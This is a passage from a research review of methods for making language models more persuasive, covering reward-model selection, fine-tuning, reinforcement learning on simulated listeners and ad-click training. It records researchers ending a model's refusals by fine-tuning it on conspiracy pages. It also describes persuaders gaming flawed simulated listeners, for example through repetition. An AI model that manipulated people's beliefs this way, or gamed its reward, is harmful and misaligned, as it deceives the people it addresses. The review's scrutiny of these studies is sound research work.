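| Model | Experiment | Effect without reward model (pp) | Effect with reward model (pp) | Gain (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 | 51% |
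| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | −2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 | 1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 | 3% |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 | 12% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 | 8% |

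The two Llama models together gained an average of about 32% over their baseline. The commercial models gained an average of 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%. The headline 51% is the gain for the weakest persuader in the table, so it is a poor guide to how much the method improves a strong one.

The commercial models gained 0.80 points on average in the third experiment but showed no detectable gain in the second (−0.08). The two results are compatible, because the second experiment had far fewer people talking to commercial models and its confidence interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes 0.80.

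Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that the reward model made the small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They warn that people with little computing power could use this method to build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards that companies put on their own models. The small Llama runs on modest hardware, but in this experiment it wrote twelve replies for every one it sent, and a version of GPT-4o chose which one to send. Training that version took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial models would need an open reward model, which these experiments did not test.

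The experiments also did not test whether the gain carries over to new topics. The second and third used 697 stances, and the reward model had already been trained on a few dozen conversations about each. It may have learned what makes an argument persuasive in general, or which arguments work on each issue.

It is also unclear whether the extra persuasion from training lasts. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, but GPT-4o had not been given any persuasion training.

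### Why similar replies leave little to choose from

The benefit of best-of-k selection depends on how much the candidate replies differ, how well the reward model can tell which is best, and how many there are. If the replies' true effects and their scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain is:

gain = spread of reply quality × accuracy of the reward model × expected maximum of k draws

The spread is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects on the listener, in percentage points. The accuracy is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. The last term is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of k random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean, on average. It is about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20.

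Suppose a model's replies have a spread of 3 points and the reward model's accuracy is 0.5. Choosing the best of 12 replies then gains 3 × 0.5 × 1.63 ≈ 2.4 points. If another model's replies have a spread of 1 point, even choosing the best of 20 gains only 1 × 0.5 × 1.87 ≈ 0.9 points. If all 20 replies were identical, choosing among them would gain nothing, however accurate the reward model was.

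The spreads and accuracy in this example are guesses, but the calculated gains are close to the measured gains of 2.3 points for the Llama models and 0.8 for the commercial models in the third experiment. The calculation also treats each conversation as a single choice. The reward model actually chose a reply at every turn, so smaller differences between individual replies could have added up to the same gain.

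Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their developers' training had made their replies more consistent. Their evidence is how much the reward model's scores varied among each model's candidate replies. But scores can vary little either because the replies are equally persuasive or because the reward model doesn't distinguish better replies from worse ones. The measured gains can't show which explanation is right, because they give only the product of the spread in the replies' persuasiveness and the reward model's accuracy. That product was about 1.4 points for the Llama models (2.32 ÷ 1.63) and 0.4 for the commercial ones (0.80 ÷ 1.87). Researchers could separate the two factors by sending listeners randomly chosen candidates and checking whether those with higher scores persuaded more.

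Generating more candidates is an inefficient way to increase the gain. Going from 12 replies to 100 raises the last term to about 2.51, so a developer would generate about eight times as many replies for a gain only about 50% larger. More varied candidates could help more, because in these experiments all the candidates for a reply followed the same instructions. The reward model could choose between two fact-based replies, but not between a fact-based reply and a story.

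Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their results a lower bound. This is plausible, but if one kind of instruction works best for most listeners, a developer could get much of the extra benefit by always using it.

### Learning from written arguments

A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit from SFT. It randomly assigned 835 American adults to five groups. Everyone gave their opinion on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, before and after reading a short text on each. One group read neutral texts, another read arguments by GPT-4, and the other three read arguments by the small Llama model at successive stages of training. All the models received personal information about the reader.

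The researchers started with a version of Llama that refused fewer requests than usual. It still sometimes declined to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which ended the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments for various claims, from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic.

The third stage was preference optimisation. The dataset recorded readers' opinions before and after each argument, and the researchers paired arguments for the same claim if one had shifted opinion by over two points more than the other. For each pair, training minimised this quantity:

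(rise in log-probability of the better argument − rise in log-probability of the worse argument − target)²

Both rises are measured from the start of this stage. Once the gap between them reaches the target, training stops widening it, which keeps the model from changing too much.

| Source of the text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
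| Llama after conspiracy training and persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 0.185 |

Dalmiere and colleagues found that persuasive supervised fine-tuning increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The researchers do not give the range of their attitude scale, so these figures cannot be converted into percentage points.

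The conspiracy-trained model is a weak comparison. It had been trained to produce the text of a conspiracy web page from the title, which is poor preparation for arguing about the penny. The next stage taught it to write an argument for a claim, and any training that did this might have helped, even if the arguments weren't unusually persuasive. The researchers used the dataset's arguments for SFT without selecting the most successful ones. A better comparison would have been a Llama model that was willing to argue but had no training in conspiracies or persuasion.

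The SFT model's advantage over the neutral texts is larger, at about 0.57 standard deviations, so it is fairly clear that its arguments changed people's minds. But each neutral text only restated the claim in one sentence, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." The comparison shows that a full argument persuades more than a bare assertion, and an untrained model's argument might also have persuaded people more than the neutral texts did.

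GPT-4 could have served as that untrained model, but it did no better than the neutral sentences. This is surprising, since it had instructions to persuade and personal information about the reader. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message by the later GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points without any conversation. Perhaps Dalmiere and colleagues' GPT-4 texts were unusually weak, or their measure of attitudes missed some of the effect. Until someone explains the result, the SFT model's large lead over GPT-4 is poor evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a small model much more persuasive than a large one.

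In a supplementary analysis, the benefit of SFT over conspiracy training was largest among readers who had disagreed most with the claims. It almost vanished among those who had agreed most, who had less room to increase their agreement. But the same analysis puts GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral texts for readers with typical starting views, while the table shows nearly identical averages for the two, so the simple averages are a safer guide.

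### Why the two studies disagree about SFT

The two results are closer than they look. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each reader's change over ten issues, which removes some of the random variation and so makes an effect look larger in standard deviations. If a reader's changes on different issues were unrelated, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations on the average would be about 0.09 on a single issue. Hackenburg and colleagues' gain of 0.26 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, and the top of its confidence interval is about 0.05.

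The rest of the gap probably comes from what the models could do before SFT. The model in the *Science* study could already hold a conversation and argue as instructed, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues applied SFT to a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning on arguments can plausibly turn a poor persuader into a decent one, but there is little evidence that it improves a model that already argues competently.

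The formats also differed. The writer of a single text can plan the whole argument, while a persuader in conversation has to answer whatever the listener raises, so a stock of good written arguments may help more with writing than with conversation.

### Has preference optimisation had a fair test?

Dalmiere and colleagues' result does not rule out a real effect. Based on their figures, preference optimisation could have increased the attitude change from the SFT model's texts by about a third or reduced it by about a quarter.

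The training data may also have been too noisy, because the "better" argument in a pair may just have had an audience that was easier to persuade. The pairs also came from the dataset used for SFT, so they contained no new arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned most of what it could from that data during SFT.

The way the researchers chose their training settings may not have helped either. They tried several and used another language model to check whether the output was coherent, but not whether it was persuasive. That check would not have penalised settings that barely changed the model.

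A stronger test would train the language model with preference optimisation on replies scored by a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used. If this worked, the language model could write the better reply at the first attempt, without having to generate eleven others.

### Learning from likes

Researchers have to pay people to report their attitudes, but social media sites and advertisers routinely record people's reactions. Singh, Singla and colleagues used such records in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Singh's team searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs in which both tweets came from the same author, appeared close together in time and had similar meanings, but received very different numbers of likes.

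Dalmiere and colleagues trained one model to explain why the more popular tweet in a pair did better, and then trained a smaller model on those explanations. They report that the smaller model became more persuasive than models such as GPT-4.

Pairing tweets this way rules out some alternative explanations, such as one author having more followers than another. Other differences remain, including the time of day and whether someone famous shared the tweet. A like also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since people who like a tweet may already have agreed with it. A model trained on likes could become good at pleasing an author's supporters without becoming better at winning over opponents.

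### Learning from clicks on advertisements

Advertising has a more useful signal, because advertisers want people to click. Researchers used clicks to train advertising models well before the current generation of chatbots. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to do this. It also describes a 2020 project that trained a model to rewrite advertisements, using pairs of versions whose click rates differed by more than 10%.

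*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a large field test by Meta. Advertisers on Facebook can enter the text of an ad and have a language model suggest variations. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and run up to five versions at once.

The existing model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It had learned by SFT from advertisements that contractors or a larger model had rewritten to meet instructions such as making the text clearer or shorter. Nobody had chosen these examples for the number of clicks they received.

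Jiang and colleagues collected past advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image, title and target audience. They paired the texts and trained a reward model to predict which one in each pair had the higher click rate. A reward model that predicted the click rate itself was worse at ranking similar texts.

They then trained the advertising model with reinforcement learning to maximise:

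predicted performance − β × drift from the original model − α × length

β and α set the size of the two penalties. The first discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier style, because the reward model's predictions might be unreliable for text that differs greatly from it. The second was needed because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

The test ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either the new model, AdLlama, or the SFT model it was trained from. Click rates were 6.7% higher among advertisers with AdLlama, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

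Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, though not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions. But Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions could raise click rates even if the average text were no better, just as generating more candidate replies helps when a reward model selects the best one. The experiment shows the benefit of giving advertisers AdLlama, but not how much of that benefit came from better writing.

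Reinforcement learning also may not account for all of the gain. AdLlama was trained on records of what people had clicked on, which the SFT model lacked. SFT on the most successful advertisements might have produced some of the same gain. Giving a model trained that way to a third group of advertisers would have shown how much of the gain came from the click data and how much from the method.

Clicking on an advertisement is real behaviour outside a laboratory, which most persuasion experiments don't measure. But a click may reflect curiosity, and someone can click without buying anything or changing their mind. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers usually care more about purchases, but they did not use them because they are too rare to give a clear signal. They suggest that the same method could improve messages about vaccination. AI persuaders' effects on support for a petition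 were almost unrelated to their effects on signing it, so a health agency would be wise to train such a model on vaccinations, or at least on appointments, rather than on clicks.

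## Can models learn to persuade by practising on simulated listeners?

Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay people to talk to their models. A simulated listener, usually a second language model instructed to hold an opinion, is far cheaper. Several teams have trained models on simulated listeners, and the models became better at persuading those listeners. Hardly anyone has tested whether this training also makes the models more persuasive to people.

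### One step of the training

In the basic training loop, researchers ask the listener model how much it agrees with a claim, have the persuader model argue for the claim, and ask the listener again. The change in agreement is the persuader's reward in reinforcement learning.

A common choice of algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the persuader attempt the same conversation several times and compares the results. Suppose four attempts raise the listener's agreement by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each attempt gets a relative score:

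relative score = (its shift − average shift of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The average shift is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The algorithm makes the wording of the last two attempts more likely and that of the first two less likely. The second attempt persuaded the listener a little, but its wording still becomes less likely because it did worse than average.

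A simulated listener can hear four versions of a conversation from the same starting point, which a person can't do. If the listener is easy to persuade, it shifts more in all four versions, but the scores stay the same because they depend on the differences between the shifts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful human conversations did not correct for easily persuaded listeners in this way.

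But dividing by the standard deviation can make trivial differences count as much as important ones. Shifts of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 would get the same scores as the much larger ones above. If all four shifts are equal, every score is zero and the persuader learns nothing from the group.

### Bayesian persuasion

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its framework on Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The theory describes how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener without lying, by choosing what information to reveal.

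For example, suppose 20 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The judge would convict nobody without evidence, and 20 people after a perfect investigation. To get more convictions, a prosecutor can choose a cruder investigation that flags all 20 guilty defendants and 20 of the innocent ones. Anyone it flags is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 40, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

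The judge's average belief still matches the truth, because 40 cases at 50% and 60 at 0% average 20%. A persuader can get more cases across the threshold, but it can't raise the average belief of a fully rational listener whose starting belief was right.

Cheng and You's training differs from the theory in two ways. The prosecutor in the theory must commit to a method of investigation in advance, but nothing holds the language model to a plan. The model is also rewarded only for how far the listener moves towards the desired end of a seven-point scale, so it can earn reward by exploiting flaws in the listener's reasoning as well as by telling the listener something new.

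The persuader was a version of Llama with 3 billion weights, and it practised on about 2,700 claims from online debates and similar sources. The listener was always the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. Cheng and You tried GRPO and an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and then tested the persuaders on two listeners they had not met in training. The table shows the average gain, in points on the seven-point scale, after three rounds of argument:

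| Persuader | Llama listener (used in training) | Mistral listener | Qwen listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama, untrained | 0.21 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Small Llama, PPO | 0.38 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| Small Llama, GRPO | 0.38 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 1.27 | 1.81 | 1.06 |

Training nearly doubled the small model's effect on the listener it practised with, but the gain was only 0.17 points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no persuasion training from the researchers, moved that listener more than three times as far. With one message instead of three rounds, the trained persuaders gained just 0.03 points.

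The improvement carried over to both new listeners, so the persuader had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than the training did. The untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved the Llama listener. A persuasiveness score therefore means little without the name of the listener, and there is no obvious reason to think that people resemble one of these listeners more than another.

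### Predicting the listener's objections

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) tried to make persuaders pay more attention to the listener. Before each reply, the persuader lists three objections the listener might have. A separate small model reads the conversation and predicts how much the listener agrees with each one. The persuader can then use these predictions to focus on the objections that seem to matter.

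Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the researchers asked the listener about both, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and combined the answers:

agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A listener who gives the claim a 3 and its opposite a 2 scores 0.625. The reward for a reply is the rise in this score as a share of the room left. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5, because the listener has covered half the remaining distance, while going from 0.2 to 0.4 earns only 0.25. (If the score falls, the penalty is the fall as a share of the starting score.)

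Han and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion weights each, using PPO. For comparison, they also trained versions with reinforcement learning (RL) but without the predictions, and versions with SFT on conversations in which the original model had succeeded. The table gives the average rise in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Persuader | Qwen listener (used in training) | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener | Average |
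|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen, RL only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, RL and predictions | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama, RL only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama, RL and predictions | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |

SFT raised the averages by less than a point, much as it did with human listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Reinforcement learning raised them much more, and the predictions added nearly 3 points on average for both models.

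Practising on one listener can make a model less persuasive to another. The Llama persuader's gains from training carried over to both new listeners, but the Qwen persuader's did not. Against Phi-4, reinforcement learning alone made the Qwen persuader less persuasive than before training, and adding the predictions only brought it back to about where it started.

On average, the full system with Qwen was 39% more persuasive than GPT-4o, the comparison that Han and colleagues emphasise. It was barely ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and the 27-billion-weight Gemma-3. The Llama version was clearly ahead of all of them on average, though DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better against Phi-4.

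The predictions didn't help without training. Giving them to the untrained Qwen model changed its effect on the training listener from 8.4 to 8.2 points. A persuader trained with lists of objections but no predicted attitudes gained 11.9 points, less than one trained with neither. Replacing the predicted attitudes with the listener's real answers hardly improved the results, so the small model's predictions seem to have been good enough.

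Training conversations were short, and the RL-only persuader began to repeat itself. When the researchers extended the test from three turns to ten, the RL-only persuader's effect levelled off and then declined, while the effect of the persuader with predictions kept growing.

### Rewarding each turn

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the persuader's replies helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE-RPO, a method that also rewards progress at each turn.

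After each exchange, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it has become more open to the proposal. The software takes the probability that the listener model gives to "yes" and subtracts the probability of "no", without waiting for a written answer. The result is a belief between −1 and 1. The software then deletes the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation.

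The reward for each turn is half the change in the average of the three beliefs. If the average rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.3. At the end, the persuader also gets 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the listener remains undecided and −3 for rejection. A model that judges the persuader's strategy then adds or subtracts up to 2 points.

Rewarding individual turns helps with the weakness in GRPO described above. If all four attempts end the same way, their final rewards may be identical, leaving the persuader nothing to learn from. The turn rewards can still differ, because some attempts may have come closer to persuading the listener than others.

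Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 1,800 scenarios, such as a doctor advising a patient, and tested it on 120 others. The listener, a larger Qwen model, had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. These are the shares of test conversations that ended in full acceptance:

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training | 25.8% |
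| Trained on the listener's final decision only | 24.2% |
| Trained on the final decision and the judge's score | 35.8% |
| Trained on the turn-by-turn reward only | 19.2% |
| PROBE-RPO, with all three | 52.5% |

The persuader trained only on turn-by-turn rewards made listeners more receptive, but those rewards gave it little incentive to ask for a decision. Many of its conversations ended in conditional acceptance. Shifting attitudes and getting someone to act are therefore different skills, even with simulated listeners.

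The balance between the rewards also mattered. When the researchers doubled the weight on turn-by-turn progress, full acceptance fell to 30.0% at best. They trained each version only once, so luck may explain part of these differences. The version with no turn-by-turn reward scored 35.8% at its best point in training but 21.7% at another, a difference almost as large as PROBE-RPO's lead over it.

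In 60 test scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, although it had not practised with either. In both cases it did better than the untrained models it was compared with.

The persuader also developed a recognisable style. About 80% of its opening messages asked what concerned the listener, and it proposed detailed plans and asked for a commitment only later. This resembles what deep canvassers and counsellors learn, but it isn't independent evidence that their approach works, because the persuader learned what succeeded under rules the researchers had chosen. Liu and colleagues had instructed the listener to resist pressure and to stop responding to any strategy the persuader used more than twice without progress.

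### Listeners who reason in different ways

One remedy is to practise on a wider range of listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The persuader prosecutes and presents the evidence in three rounds. GPT-5-mini plays the court and is told to update its belief in the defendant's guilt according to an equation.

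One equation is a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable exponents:

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When both exponents are 1, the court uses ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If it starts at even odds and hears evidence of strength 3, it reaches odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of guilt. With β = 2 it overreacts and reaches 90%, and with β = 0.5 it underreacts and reaches about 63%.

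Other listeners stay closer to their original belief than the evidence justifies, discount evidence selectively, or give extra weight to evidence that forms a coherent story.

The researchers trained three persuader models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version of each model practised only on Bayesian listeners, and another practised on a mixture of listener types. Listeners' belief began at 50%, so it could rise by at most 50 percentage points.

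| Persuader | Untrained | Trained on Bayesian listeners | Trained on mixed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

These averages come from tests on a mixture of listeners similar to the one used in training, which favours the last column. Even so, Llama and Mistral improved mostly from practising at all, and less from the variety of listeners.

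Cheng and colleagues also tested the persuaders on a more realistic mixture of listeners. They took the listeners' α and β values from estimates for 446 court sessions, based on the verdicts in 56,623 cases. Training on mixed listeners instead of Bayesian ones raised the average shift from 0.257 to 0.440 for Llama and from 0.204 to 0.344 for Qwen. For Mistral, it fell slightly, from 0.419 to 0.390. Mixed training may have helped Mistral less because its Bayesian-trained version already did well.

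The mixture is only partly realistic. A language model estimated the strength of the evidence in each case, so errors in its estimates would distort the values of α and β. The listener was also GPT-5-mini following a formula, whereas real jurors may respond to a witness's manner, or to their own feelings about the crime, in ways that no value of α or β can capture.

### How realistic are simulated listeners?

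Moore and colleagues ran the best test of how realistic simulated listeners are, comparing them with their message-by-message record of real people's views. They tested two ordinary language-model listeners and one they had designed for the purpose.

The purpose-built listener keeps track of a small network of related beliefs. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model breaks each of the persuader's messages into separate points, and a formula adjusts the beliefs that each point affects. The language model then writes a reply that fits the adjusted beliefs.

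Another language model read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the listener's reported beliefs, and scored from 0 to 100 how human the listener seemed. Real people averaged 80, the purpose-built listener 81, and the two ordinary simulated listeners about 64.

In a second check, Moore and colleagues used the simulations to predict the beliefs of people who had started with similar views. The purpose-built listener was barely more accurate than the other two, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 for both. A listener can evidently seem more human to a language model without predicting people's beliefs much better.

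More worryingly, mere repetition could sway the ordinary listeners. The researchers built a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated one sentence saying the claim was true or false. It moved these listeners' beliefs 8 to 10 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case it moved the listener by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 1. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the useless one came first with one ordinary listener and second with the other, but last with the purpose-built listener.

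Nobody tested the useless persuader on people, so we don't know how it would do, but it seems very unlikely to beat GPT-5. A persuader that practised on a listener swayed by repetition could learn to repeat itself. Some methods guard against this. For example, Han and colleagues penalised repetition, and Liu and colleagues told their listener to resist it. But these fixes only work for flaws that researchers have noticed.

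A more rational simulated listener isn't necessarily more like a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people in 66% of attempts and human persuaders in 45%. A perfectly rational program given the same information would have been persuaded far less often in both cases. A persuader that practised only on rational listeners would have little chance to learn whatever made people easier to persuade.

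*Ψ-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging. It gave simulated listeners the profiles of real participants and had both the participants and their simulated counterparts talk to the same persuader. A judge model gave the two sets of conversations similar average scores. But this result for one persuader doesn't show that simulated listeners would rank several persuaders correctly or reward the right changes in training.

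### Have people met these persuaders?

None of the four training studies above tested its persuaders on people. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated listener's changes of mind looked reasonable. Han and colleagues had experts read 100 conversations and guess the listener's final attitude. The experts were right 78% of the time, which shows that the listener's stated attitude matched its words, but not that a person would have been persuaded. Liu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results transfer to people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also relies on simulated listeners and acknowledges that they may not respond as real people do.

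A few other persuaders trained with reinforcement learning have talked to people. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) describes an early one that asked users to give to charity. One user donated 50 cents and praised its patience. However, the training aimed to reduce repetition and inconsistency, not to increase donations.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, started from existing conversations about charity and mental health. One language model reviewed each conversation and suggested better replies, and a second wrote how the conversation might then have continued. Because the researchers had noticed that ordinary language models made simulated listeners too agreeable, they trained the second model on the original conversations, and trained another version on the least successful quarter to imitate difficult listeners.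 They then trained a persuader on the real and imagined conversations together. Hong and colleagues report that it greatly outperformed existing dialogue systems in a study with real users. This is the most direct evidence that practice with partly simulated listeners can improve a system's performance with people, although this method stayed much closer to real conversations than the other methods did.

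*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested the same persuaders on both simulated listeners and people. The persuaders had to convince residents to flee a wildfire. The researchers' system used reinforcement learning to choose a style for each reply, such as empathetic or directive, and left the language model that wrote the reply unchanged. They compared it with a model with only basic instructions and one that could look up examples from earlier conversations.

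| System | Success with simulated residents | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| With examples | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| Trained choice of style | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |

The trained system did worst with simulated residents and best with people, so someone relying on the simulation would have abandoned it. But with people it beat basic instructions by only two conversations out of 54, and both that lead and its deficit in the simulation could be chance. Zhang and colleagues report slightly different percentages for people because they average across the residents' characters. The participants were also playing assigned characters, and agreeing to leave an imaginary house had no real consequences for them.

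Meta's advertising model reached far more people, but it learned from real clicks, not from simulated listeners.

The missing experiment is a randomised comparison, on people, of a persuader before and after it trains on simulated listeners. It would not be especially expensive. If attitudes vary as much as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments (a standard deviation of about 15 points), about 900 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2 percentage points. That is a small fraction of the number who took part in those experiments.

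## Do models become more persuasive without being trained to persuade?

Most of the language models that people use have had no special training in persuasion, yet they can still change minds when someone asks them to. Developers make them larger and retrain them as assistants, and users write the instructions and may supply personal data. The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each of these adds, so it is possible to set them beside the reward model described earlier:

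| Change | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, same post-training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a plain request to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Reward model, two Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |

All the models in these comparisons had instructions to persuade, so the figures measure how well models persuade on request, not how much they influence people without being asked to.

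### Larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in the first stage of its training, when it learns to predict text. For models with published details, their figures follow a standard approximation:

computing power = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

Training the smallest model, a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion weights, on 2.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Training the largest open model, Llama with 405 billion weights, took about 5,000 times as many.

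To separate the effect of size from the effect of later training, the researchers trained the open models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). At that rate, the 5,000-fold difference between the smallest and the largest corresponds to nearly 7 points. Individual pairs of models can differ from the trend. The large Llama had about 50 times the computing power of the small one, and beat it by 3.5 points in the first experiment but only 1.7 in the second.

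Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, where the estimated gain was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). Grok-3 had roughly 12 times the computing power of GPT-4o, yet its persuasive effect was 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Companies rarely publish computing figures, so these are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 rests partly on hints from industry insiders. Errors in the estimates would tend to hide a real trend. Companies also train their models differently after the first stage, and those differences could easily outweigh a point or two from size.

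The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, has sometimes overstated this result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that persuasiveness rises with size among both open and commercial models, but the published estimate doesn't support that for the commercial ones.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

In a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. The researchers assumed that both had used the same computing power in pretraining, so that they differed only in post-training. This gap is the clearest sign that something other than size affects how persuasive a model is.

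AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* points out that this gain exceeds the 3.19 points the researchers would predict from 100 times more computing power. The margin is small and depends on how the gap is measured. Without the reward model, the two versions' effects were 11.76 and 8.62 points, a difference of 3.14, which is just below the prediction. With it, the difference was 3.85. The average of the two differences is 3.50, so the published figure probably combines them. It is safer to conclude that seven months of OpenAI's work on one model increased its persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would be predicted to.

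Post-training by a large company doesn't always have this effect. The large Llama and GPT-4o were trained with almost the same estimated computing power. Llama, post-trained on only 100,000 ordinary conversations, had an effect of 7.6 points in the second experiment, less than a point below the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore came from changes OpenAI made after that version.

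The experiment can't show which change made the newer version more persuasive. OpenAI may have taught it to follow instructions more closely, write longer answers, hedge less or adopt a friendlier tone, and any of these might help it persuade. It may also have learned newer facts. One clue is that its lead was largest when the researchers told both versions to use facts and evidence. That instruction raised the number of checkable claims the newer version made from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. Better instruction-following could explain this, but so could a general tendency to write more.

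OpenAI could find out by testing copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training. Outside researchers could take an open model, add one part of post-training at a time, and measure the effect on listeners. Without such a test, a developer might make its assistant more persuasive while trying only to make it more helpful, and not know which change was responsible.

Training can also reduce persuasiveness. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro swayed people most on finance and least on health, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*. The researchers suggested that safety training had made the model's answers about health cautious and repetitive, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and less engaging on that subject. But the subjects differ in other ways, and people may be harder to persuade about health.

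### Asking for facts and evidence

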